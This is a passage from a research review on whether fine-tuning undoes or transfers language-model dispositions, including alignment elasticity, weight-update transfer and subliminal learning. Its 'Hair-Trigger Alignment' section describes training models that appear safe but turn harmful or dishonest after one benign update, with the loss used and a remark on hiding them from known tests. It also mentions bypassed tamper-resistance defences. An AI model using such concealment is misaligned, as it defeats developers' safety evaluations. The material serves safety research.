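In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning reverses a weight edit in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They edited the weights so that the models rarely refused harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which roughly one answer in a thousand was a refusal. On average, refusals returned to about two-thirds of their original rate, yet fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit in every run. The models had recovered the behaviour through some other mechanism, which the researchers did not identify.

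The small percentage may overstate how much of the edit was still active, because the formula counts every part of the edit equally and a few parts may have had most of the effect on refusals. Still, the result shows that restored behaviour is poor evidence that the weights were restored. The same measurement on Askin and colleagues' repaired models would show whether retraining removed the harmful change or only outweighed it.

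Another way to test whether fine-tuning has erased a disposition is to teach it again. If it was erased completely, relearning should take as long as learning it the first time. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, aligned models, weakened the alignment with further fine-tuning and then aligned them again. The second alignment was faster than the first in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and positive or negative sentiment.

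Their explanation is that the first alignment affects the wording of good answers as well as their frequency. Suppose a model learns to refuse harmful requests with a particular phrase. Later training may make refusals rare, but the model can still prefer that phrase when it does refuse. New refusal examples then fit what it would already write, so they have a larger effect.

By the same logic, a repaired model might relearn its old misbehaviour faster than it first acquired it, even if it rarely gives misaligned answers after the repair.

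### The elasticity claim

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general reason why alignment is easy to undo. It argues that language models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, like a stretched spring returning to its original length.

Their argument treats training as data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, and a model of limited size has to divide its capacity between datasets. According to their theorem, when new data disturbs the model, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

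|*D*₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₂| · Δ₂

|*D*| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the increase in the gap between the model's predictions and that dataset. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens 10,000 times as much. Two springs joined end to end behave the same way, because the weaker one stretches more.

The theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

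In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a model moved back towards its earlier behaviour. The gaps ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to about 0.1. This is fairly weak evidence, since the earlier versions' answers might have been easier to predict.

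In a second experiment, the researchers trained models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but their safety fell faster after a few unsafe examples, and they ended up less safe than the others. Safety also fell more steeply at first in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

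*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses elasticity to explain why alignment is fragile. But Huang and colleagues found that strongly misaligned models are also easy to reverse, so the rebound works in both directions. We would not expect this if there were a special pull towards pretraining.

Their theory divides the effect of a fine-tuning step into two forces. Let *s* be the probability that the model's answer will be aligned. Let *q*⁺ be the probabilities of the next token when the answer turns out to be aligned, *q*⁻ the probabilities when it doesn't, and *p* the probabilities in the training data. In the simplest version,

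driving force = Σ (*q*⁺ − *q*⁻) *p*

rebound force = −*s* Σ (*q*⁺)² + (1 − *s*) Σ (*q*⁻)²

where each sum runs over all tokens. A positive total makes the model more aligned. The total is then multiplied by *s*(1 − *s*), so behaviour changes slowly when almost all or almost no answers are aligned.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers to harmful requests are refusals, and its harmful answers open with one of ten equally likely tokens. If every refusal opens with the same token, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If refusals also open with one of ten equally likely tokens, the force is only −0.08. Less varied training answers should therefore make alignment easier to reverse, and Huang and colleagues saw this pattern when they changed the diversity of their safety data.

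The model moves only during training, so the word "force" can mislead. If the training data matched the model's own answers, the driving force in the example with uniform refusals would be +0.89, which would exactly cancel the rebound. The rebound has a visible effect only when the new data doesn't support the current behaviour.

The return of refusals in Glass and colleagues' experiment also fits poorly with the original claim, because fine-tuning on mostly unrelated data moved those models back towards a behaviour from assistant training, not towards the behaviour of the pretrained model. The effect Ji and colleagues observed seems real, but a model's history and the content of the new data explain it better than the size of the pretraining data alone.

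### Identical answers, different futures

All the tests so far measure a model's behaviour after an update. A developer would prefer to know before the update whether the model will stay aligned. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no test of the model's answers can guarantee that it will, even with unlimited questions.

Their proof uses the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Take two successive matrices with no other function between them, so that the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *A*,

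(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The two versions give the same answer to every input, but they have different gradients, so a training step changes them differently.

A small example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose *W*₁ turns a harmless training example into the hidden vector (1, 1) and a harmful request into (1, −0.5). If we train only *W*₂, a gradient step changes the output for the harmful request by

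−η*e* (*h* · *h*₀)

where *e* is the error on the training example, and *h* and *h*₀ are the two hidden vectors. This is the gradient overlap that causes spillover. Let η*e* be 0.01.

| Version of the network | Hidden vectors | Overlap | Change in output for the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) and (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.005 |
| Second coordinate × 10 | (1, 10) and (1, −5) | −49 | +0.49 |
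| First coordinate × 10 | (10, 1) and (10, −0.5) | 99.5 | −0.995 |

In the last two rows, we divide the matching entry of *W*₂ by 10, so all three networks give identical answers before the update. Updating on the same harmless example then pushes the output for the harmful request slightly down in one network, far up in another and far down in the third.

Bakman and colleagues trained both matrices in their proof and showed that a suitable *A* can move the output for a forbidden input to any chosen value. With more hidden units, a single *A* can do this for many forbidden inputs at once. The number of bad answers a network can conceal this way grows in proportion to its spare width.

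The proof makes several assumptions:

- The network takes one step of plain gradient descent with squared loss, though Bakman and colleagues expect the result to extend to other losses.
- Only the last two matrices change, and all earlier layers stay frozen.
- The model makes some error on the update data. The forbidden input must also share some structure with that data, but the two can't lead to hidden vectors that point along the same line.

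Under these conditions, a fragile twin exists for a well-behaved network. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces one.

To find out whether real language models can be this fragile, the researchers trained some deliberately. They minimised the sum of two losses:

*L*(*w*; good answers) + *L*(*w* − η∇*L*(*w*; harmless data); bad answers)

The first term keeps the current model well behaved. The second simulates a training step on harmless data and rewards bad answers from the resulting model. The harmless data was 32 examples from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset. The table gives the share of safe responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after one real training step.

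| Model | Before | After a step on Alpaca | After a step on Dolly, another instruction dataset | After a step on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile Llama-3.2-3B | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Fragile Mistral-7B | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original. Similar training produced models that became dishonest after one step, or revealed facts they had supposedly forgotten. The method failed with steps ten times smaller, as the models either misbehaved from the start or didn't change after the update.

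Unlike the pair in the proof, these fragile models don't match the originals exactly, so a thorough enough test might expose them. But whoever trains such a model could add the questions from any known test to the good answers in the first term. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether fragility this extreme arises by accident.

A tester who has the weights can fine-tune a copy and test that instead. The choice of update matters, because a single step on school maths would have missed nearly all of the danger in the fragile models. The tester could also use limited-parameter fine-tuning, which Kane and colleagues used to look for hidden behaviour. Fierro and Roger suggest comparing a model's weight changes with an "evil" direction in weight space. In their tests, the cosine between the two identified most of the fine-tuning runs on data that causes emergent misalignment, without requiring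 any misaligned answers from the models. Nobody has yet shown that either method would detect a model built to be fragile.

### Training a model to resist

Almost the same recipe can aim for the opposite result. In tamper-resistant training, the imaginary step uses harmful data, and the second term rewards good answers afterwards:

*L*(*w*; good answers) + *L*(*w* − η∇*L*(*w*; harmful data); good answers)

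The optimiser searches for weights that won't produce harmful behaviour even after a harmful update. In practice, the developer has to simulate many such updates during training.

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a defence of this kind in 2025, and other groups proposed defences based on different principles. These defences made models more robust to the attacks their developers had considered but, according to Bakman and colleagues, a later evaluation by Qi and others found that attackers could bypass them by adapting their methods. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, because the developer has to choose the simulated attacks in advance and the attacker can respond to them. The fragile models had a similar weakness, since their hidden behaviour appeared after updates that resembled the simulated one but mostly not after a training step on maths.

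Training for a flatter minimum takes a different approach. Instead of simulating particular attacks, the developer looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood is safe:

minimise over *w* the largest value of *L*(*w* + δ), for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ *r*

Here *L* measures unsafe behaviour and *r* is the size of the neighbourhood. The damage grows with the square of the step, so if the curvature is reduced a hundredfold, an update must move the weights ten times as far to do the same harm. This helps against small accidental changes, but an attacker can train for longer or use a higher learning rate.

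Such training aims for the kind of flatness found in a wide safety basin, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a wide basin protects a model much better against random noise than against training on harmful examples. Flatness is also hard to verify from behaviour, because the matrix *A* in Bakman and colleagues' proof can make a network's loss much steeper without changing any of its answers.

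Developers can also filter the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues recommend this because it changes the behaviour they expect a model to return to, though they warn that it is expensive. If small edits mostly bring out what a model has already learned, removing the relevant text should force an attacker to teach the behaviour from scratch.

Askin and colleagues tested part of this idea in their artificial language. They pretrained four small networks on data in which 32.5% to 100% of the answers were of the type they later labelled misaligned. They aligned each network and then trained it on a few misaligned examples from one narrow area. On the hardest task, misalignment in other areas was about 7% in the network pretrained on the smallest share of misaligned answers and about 15% in the network pretrained on the largest. On the easiest task, it was between 15% and 18% in all four.

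Reducing the unwanted answers limited the spread of misalignment on the hard task but had almost no effect on the easy one. Even the cleanest dataset contained many unwanted answers, so the experiment doesn't show what complete filtering would achieve. The networks were also far smaller than a modern language model.

Filtering probably works better for specialised knowledge than for dispositions. A developer can try to remove technical documents about a dangerous subject, and a model that has never seen them can't recall what they contain. But flattery, carelessness and cruelty appear throughout fiction, history and everyday conversation, and a model needs some grasp of them to understand people or recognise harmful requests. Since a working direction for evil can form very early in pretraining, a filter would probably have to remove a great deal of ordinary text to prevent it.

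## Does fine-tuning carry over to the next model version?

A disposition that came from fine-tuning could carry over to a new model version in two ways. A developer could add the weight changes from the old fine-tuning to the new version's weights, or fine-tune the new version on the same examples. Adding the old changes works only if the two versions are closely related, and even two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one training run can be too far apart. Fine-tuning on the same examples doesn't require the versions to be closely related. How far the resulting disposition spreads is fairly predictable even across unrelated models, with typical errors of about ten percentage points.

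### Adding an old update to a new model

Let *w*₁ be the old version's pretrained weights and *w*₂ the new version's, and let *w*₁′ and *w*₂′ be the same weights after fine-tuning. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, started from the guess that similar training moves both versions in a similar way:

*w*₁′ − *w*₁ ≈ *w*₂′ − *w*₂

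If this is right, *w*₂ + (*w*₁′ − *w*₁) should behave like a fine-tuned version of the new model, without any further training.

They tested this on Llama 3.0 and 3.1, two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. Meta publishes each version both as a pretrained model and as a fine-tuned assistant, labeled "Instruct". The table gives scores on five of the six tests.

| Model | School maths | Competition maths | Advanced science | General knowledge | Following instructions |
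|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 with the 3.0 update | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

Adding the 3.0 update to the pretrained 3.1 model made it follow instructions slightly better than Meta's own 3.1 assistant, but its competition maths score was close to the 3.0 assistant's and far below the 3.1 assistant's. Adding the 3.1 update to the pretrained 3.0 model raised its competition maths score from 17.3 to 44.7. Much of the maths skill therefore came with the update, whichever pretrained model it was added to.

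Of the behaviours tested, following instructions is the closest to a disposition. Lin and colleagues' results show that broad changes in behaviour can carry over to a new version. They don't show that harmful changes do, because the tests did not measure sycophancy, honesty or harmful advice.

An update from an old model can also improve a new assistant that has already had its own fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages and added each resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy, but fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala. Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct, so the update could add little.

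### Checkpoints from one training run

To find out when the method fails, Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B as if they were successive versions. The first stage of the model's pretraining lasted 929,000 steps and used mostly web text, and the second added higher-quality text and more science and maths. The researchers fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples and added each resulting weight change to the other checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on school maths for two of the receiving checkpoints.

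| Update added | Checkpoint from the end of stage one | Checkpoint from the end of stage two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 65.5% |
| From one-third of the way through stage one | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| From two-thirds of the way through stage one | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| From the end of stage one | 60.4% (its own update) | 70.3% |
| From halfway through stage two | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| From the end of stage two | 24.0% | 75.5% (its own update) |

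A fine-tuning update from early in the run reduced the final checkpoint's accuracy by more than two-thirds, even though both checkpoints had the same ancestor and were fine-tuned on the same maths examples. An update from halfway through stage two worked slightly better than the final checkpoint's own update. A common origin therefore doesn't guarantee that an update will transfer, because the weights can change too much between checkpoints.

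Lin and colleagues also conclude that stronger models benefit more from fine-tuning updates transferred from another version. But the two checkpoints from stage two were only 6,000 steps apart, while neighbouring checkpoints in stage one were about 300,000 steps apart. The smaller gap could explain the better results just as well.

A badly matched update did no lasting harm. Adding the earliest update to the final checkpoint gave an accuracy of 19.6%, but fine-tuning then raised it to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Some of this advantage may come from extra training, since the earliest update already came from about one pass through the same examples.

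### Linear mode connectivity

Lin and colleagues explain these results by linear mode connectivity. Two networks have this property if the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights:

*w*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) *w*₁ + *t* *w*₂, for *t* from 0 to 1

The researchers inferred the property from which transfers succeeded, and did not measure the loss along the lines.

The first-order calculation for small weight changes shows why it might matter. A small update δ shifts a behaviour by *g* · δ, where *g* is the gradient of that behaviour at the old weights. At the new weights, the gradient is approximately

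*g* + *H*(*w*₂ − *w*₁)

where *H* is the matrix of the behaviour's second derivatives. If the second term is small, the update has nearly the same effect on both versions. This is likely after a short period of further pretraining, when most parts of the network still do what they did before. If the second term is large, the update can have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite one.

If the loss stays flat along the straight line between two networks' weights, that suggests their parts still have matching roles, since blending weights with different roles would usually make the networks in between perform worse. A particular update still might not transfer, because an individual disposition can change even where the loss is flat.

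### Swapping two hidden units

Networks that start from different random weights usually fail this test, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, which has little to do with what the networks have learned. If we reorder the units and reorder the next layer's weights to match, the network computes the same function.

Suppose a tiny network has two hidden units and scores how cautious its advice is. In network A, the first unit is 1 for medical questions and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for cooking questions and 0 otherwise. The output weights are (1, −1), so medical advice scores 1 and cooking advice scores −1. Network B is the same network with its units swapped, so its first unit responds to cooking, its second responds to medicine, and its output weights are (−1, 1).

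We now fine-tune A to give reckless medical advice, which changes its output weights by (−2, 0).

| Network | Output weights | Medical question | Cooking question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Halfway between A and B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A with its update | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| B with A's update | (−3, 1) | 1 | −3 |
| B with A's update reordered to (0, −2) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

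A and B behave identically, but averaging their weights produces a network that can't distinguish medicine from cooking. A's update also has the wrong effect in B, making cooking advice more reckless and leaving medical advice unchanged. Reordering the update completely corrects its effect in B.

A permutation matrix *P* reorders the units of a layer. Replacing *W*₁ with *PW*₁ and the next matrix *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*ᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits, so two independent training runs have practically no chance of ending up with the same order. But a new version trained from the old weights starts with the old order.

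### What re-basin can repair

Re-basin methods search for the permutation that best matches one network's units to another's. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a re-basin method for transformers. There are too many permutations to try them all, so the method works through the layers one at a time and repeats until the matches stop changing.

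Attention layers consist of separate heads, each with its own weights, so treating a whole layer as one list of units could move units from one head into another and change what the layer computes. Rinaldi and colleagues first pair up whole heads by comparing the singular values of their matrices, which don't depend on the order of the units. They then match the units within each pair. They also keep vectors in the same order wherever the network adds them together, as in the residual stream.

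The researchers tested this on two image models with the same design but different pretraining data. They fine-tuned the older model on each task, reordered the resulting weight changes, and added them to the newer model without further training.

| Images to classify | New model's accuracy | Change with the plain update | Change with the reordered update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 49.02% | −7.62 points | +4.95 points |
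| Textures | 47.50% | −0.15 points | +0.21 points |
| Traffic signs | 43.42% | −5.39 points | +1.10 points |
| House numbers | 45.97% | −22.00 points | +3.64 points |

Reordering prevented the damage but recovered little of the skill. The fine-tuned old model scored above 95% on every task except textures, where it reached 75%, while the new model with the reordered update never scored above 54%. When the researchers used ten labelled images per class to adjust how strongly the update was applied in each layer, the gain on house numbers rose to 10.52 points. With the same adjustment, the plain update still left accuracy 15.98 points below the new model's original level.

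Permutations can't fully repair the mismatch because independent networks are not reordered copies of each other. One network may use three units to represent a feature that another represents with one, or may lack the feature. Attention heads also contain pairs of matrices with no other function between them, so the invertible matrix *A* from Bakman and colleagues' proof can mix units there as well as reorder them. Finally, a permutation requires both networks to have the same number of units, so it can't match a model to a wider successor.

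Rinaldi and colleagues did not test chat models or dispositions, but their results suggest that someone who has only a harmful weight update from an old model would struggle to make it work in a successor trained from scratch. Anyone who still has the training examples can instead fine-tune the successor on them.

### Retraining the new version on the same examples

The same fine-tuning may affect a new version more or less strongly than its predecessor. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, made GPT-4.1 misaligned much more often than the earlier GPT-4o, but the misalignment rates alone don't show whether GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code more thoroughly or generalized from it more broadly.

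Mukherjee and colleagues tested how well results from other models predict the spread. They fitted the line linking in-domain and out-of-domain rates to four of their five models, then used it to predict the fifth model's out-of-domain rates. They repeated this for every model and every pairing of a training subject with a test subject, for a total of 90 tests.

They scored the predictions with a version of *R*². A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the predictions were no better than using the missing model's own average, and a negative score means they were worse.

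| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 50 | 40 |
| Median *R*² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative *R*² | 7 | 0 |
| Median error in the predicted rate | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

Sycophancy looks much more predictable when measured by *R*², but the errors in percentage points were nearly the same. *R*² compares the errors with how much the true rates vary, so the same error gives a lower score when the rates are close together. The lowest *R*², −6.81, was for OLMo trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, but its error of 14.3 points was only moderately worse than usual.

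With an error of ten points, a predicted rate of 20% could easily turn out to be 10% or 30%. A developer can use such a prediction to see that a lesson will spread, but not to be sure that it will stay rare.

The prediction also requires the new model's in-domain rate, so a developer has to fine-tune the successor before using the prediction. The developer then doesn't need to test the other subjects.

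None of the five models is a later version of another, although two are different sizes of Qwen2.5. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model family at a time out of the fit, including both Qwen models together, the median scores fell only slightly, to 0.65 for unsafe advice and 0.92 for sycophancy. The predictions therefore don't seem to depend on fitting to a model from the same family. This is encouraging for predictions about successors, but a direct test would compare several generations of one family.

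### The luck of the pretraining run

Even a successor with the same design and pretraining data could respond differently to fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The data described 5,175 cities through statements such as the distance between two of them, without giving their coordinates.

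The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each connected two cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test problems mixed cities from both groups.

The models' pretraining losses fell within a 5% range. After fine-tuning, the median model solved 89% of new problems of the kind it had trained on, but accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the random seed for fine-tuning usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed. Pretraining loss did not reliably predict which models would do well, since the 27 models with the lowest loss included only 2 of the best 15.

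The difference came from the models' internal maps of the cities. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to match a good model's internal activations, their accuracy on mixed problems rose to about 28%. Training them to match the good model's outputs had no such effect, although it made their answers more like the good model's. Two models can therefore give similar answers before fine-tuning and still generalise differently afterwards.

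The researchers also fine-tuned ten pretraining runs each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and tested whether the models could combine two facts learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller model and from 30% to 54% for the larger one. The spread was narrower than in the artificial task but still substantial.

These results seem to conflict with the shared line for dispositions, because runs with similar in-domain accuracy had very different out-of-domain accuracy. The difference may arise because the angle task requires an accurate internal map, which only a few of the runs formed, whereas all the chat models could already give unsafe advice. If so, dispositions that fine-tuning only brings out should vary less between pretraining runs than skills that depend on a particular internal structure. Fine-tuning many pretraining runs of one chat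 model on bad advice would test this.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, so a disposition may also reach a successor through that text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. A journal version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

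*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for subliminal learning. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a student on the rest, without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, but not when the teacher and student had independent starting weights.

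Gradients offer an explanation. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that acquiring the trait moves the teacher by *d*. Take any unrelated output, such as the score for the number 412, and let *q* be its gradient. The teacher's score for 412 shifts by *q* · *d*. A student that learns to match the new score takes the step

η(*q* · *d*) *q*

and the inner product of this step with *d* is

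η(*q* · *d*)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait. For example, let *d* be (1, 1, 0), *q* be (1, 0, 1) and η be 0.5. The teacher's score rises by 1, the student moves by (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the inner product of that move with *d* is 0.5. If *q* is (−1, 0, 1) instead, the teacher's score falls by 1 and the student moves by (0.5, 0, −0.5), but the inner product is still 0.5. Each unrelated output either pushes the student in the same general direction or doesn't move it, so the pushes can add up over thousands of examples.

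If the teacher and student start from different weights, the square becomes a product of two unrelated quantities, which is as likely to be negative as positive. This is because the gap between the two models' scores then depends partly on where each started, and the student's gradients for numbers and animals needn't overlap in the way the teacher's do.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for networks with many outputs. The experiments used networks that recognise handwritten digits and have extra outputs with no role in the task. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could then classify digits far better than chance, provided it had the same starting weights as the teacher. The derived result is exact only for single small training steps.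 In longer training, part of the effect keeps its sign, but contributions from other examples can work against it.

### How much of the start must two models share?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary for transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. For instance, Qwen chose cats in 2.0% of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, and in 1.2% afterward.

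Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that sharing starting weights with the teacher makes a student much more likely to pick up its preference, but isn't necessary. They used versions of Pythia-160M that shared their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. They tried many training settings and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did.

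| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between models that shared neither happened too often to be chance, but it was usually tiny. The medians also leave out the students that didn't beat the controls, so the average effect was even smaller. Starting weights mattered less in a second set of models, from the OLMo family, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for all the other pairs. Pairs that shared only their starting weights had no advantage over the rest of those other pairs.

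Part of the signal was how often each number occurred. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. If the frequencies alone are enough, they might have a similar effect on a student with different weights, but the researchers ran this test only with matching models.

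The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen, with its default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. At the most effective LoRA rank, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves with the same prompt, but only 12.9% did without it, compared with an original rate of 8.9%. In their experiments the effect also disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues obtained the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so LoRA can't be essential in every model.

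Filtering the old model's text may therefore not keep every trait out of a successor that continues from the old weights. A successor with fresh starting weights is much better protected, provided it learns only from the filtered text. Many developers instead distill from the teacher's next-token probabilities, which also cover words that never appear in the text. Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they removed 43 tokens (the various spellings of ten animals' names) from the calculation, the students picked up much less of the teacher's animal preference. Much of that preference had therefore passed through the teacher's probabilities for the animals' names.

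## Do other existing architectures behave the same way?

In the few tests so far, models that depart from the standard transformer have behaved much like transformers. Narrow fine-tuning on bad advice changed a state-space model about as broadly as it changed transformers, and researchers have found an activation direction that controls refusal in each of the other model types covered here. However, most of this evidence concerns activations rather than weight changes, and all of these models learned from similar text.

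Qwen3.5-27B, which edited its own weights, is not a standard transformer because most of its layers carry a running state forward. Its edit is one of the few made outside that architecture.

### How each architecture processes text

The state that a model such as Mamba carries forward has a fixed size, whereas attention in a transformer can look back at each earlier token separately. In simplified form, a Mamba layer computes

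*h*ₜ = exp(Δₜ*A*) *h*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ*B*ₜ *x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ + *D* *x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the input at token *t*, *h*ₜ is the state and *y*ₜ is the output. Training fixes *A* and *D*, while the layer computes the step size Δₜ, *B*ₜ and *C*ₜ from the current input. Suppose the state is a single number, *A* is −1 and *B*ₜ is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the layer keeps 90% of the old state and adds a tenth of the input, while with a step size of 2 it keeps 14% and adds twice the input. The step size therefore controls how much of the old state each token overwrites.

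Recurrent models such as RWKV also carry a state from token to token, but update it differently. Each layer of RWKV-6 blends the current token's vector with the previous token's, an operation called token shift. The first part of the layer, time-mix, uses the blend to update a state that gradually fades. The second part, channel-mix, serves a similar purpose to a transformer's feed-forward layer.

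Hybrids combine the two approaches. Zamba2-7B consists mostly of Mamba layers, with an attention block at regular intervals. These blocks share just two sets of attention weights, so an edit to one set would affect the computation at several depths.

A mixture-of-experts model is a transformer with several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer. For each token, a small router gives every expert a probability *p*ₑ, picks the few with the highest values and adds up their outputs:

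*y* = Σ *p*ₑ *FFN*ₑ(*x*)

Most of the weights are therefore unused for any given token. An edit to a single expert would act only on the tokens that the router sends to it, so the edit would be conditional even if it added the same vector each time.

Masked diffusion language models start with an answer made up entirely of blanks. At each step, the network predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and turns the rest back into blanks for the next step. LLaDA, the best-known example, still uses transformer layers, but its attention runs in both directions, so its prediction for the first token can depend on the last.

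All five types have a residual stream and are trained by gradient descent, two of the properties that help explain why small edits can have broad effects in transformers.

### Fine-tuning a state-space model

The most relevant evidence comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who fine-tuned four transformers and Falcon Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Falcon Mamba lay close to the same line linking in-domain and out-of-domain rates as the transformers. Most of the points come from transformers, so a good overall fit could hide one unusual model, but the clearest outlier was OLMo, a transformer.

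The choice of which blocks to train also had similar effects in Falcon Mamba and the transformers. In at least eight of ten comparisons for unsafe advice, training the last three of Falcon Mamba's 64 blocks gave a lower slope than training the first three. Training only the first three sometimes gave a steeper slope than training the whole model, as it did in some of the transformers.

These results suggest that attention isn't necessary for narrow training to change a model's behavior more broadly. However, they come from a single 7-billion-parameter state-space model, and nobody seems to have run the same test on RWKV or Zamba2.

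### Rotating one model's activations onto another's

Two models can behave alike but represent a disposition differently. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested whether a transformer and a state-space model share a representation of harmful requests. They studied activations and did not fine-tune the models or edit their weights, so their results bear only indirectly on small weight changes.

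They gave the same harmful and harmless prompts to Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon Mamba-7B and recorded both models' activations. They then looked for the rotation *R* that best maps Llama's activations *X*ₛ onto Falcon Mamba's activations *X*ₜ:

minimise ‖*RX*ₛ − *X*ₜ‖, subject to *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*

The condition forces *R* to preserve all lengths and angles (strictly speaking, it also allows reflections).

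A rotation is a stricter test than an arbitrary linear map because it can match two models' representations only if the models already arrange the prompts in a similar way. Suppose one model represents two prompts as (3, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, and another represents them as (3, 0) and (3, 1), which are about 18 degrees apart. A linear map can turn the first pair into the second by shearing the space, but a rotation can't, because it preserves angles. A flexible enough linear map could even construct a refusal direction in the second model from unrelated information in the first.

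To test the rotation, Bosco and Srinivasan trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise harmful prompts from Llama's activations. They rotated the probe into Falcon Mamba and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The rotated probe scored 1.00. The score fell to 0.33 when the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, pairing Llama's activation for one prompt with Falcon Mamba's activation for another. A rotation therefore works only if it is fitted on pairs of activations from the same prompt.

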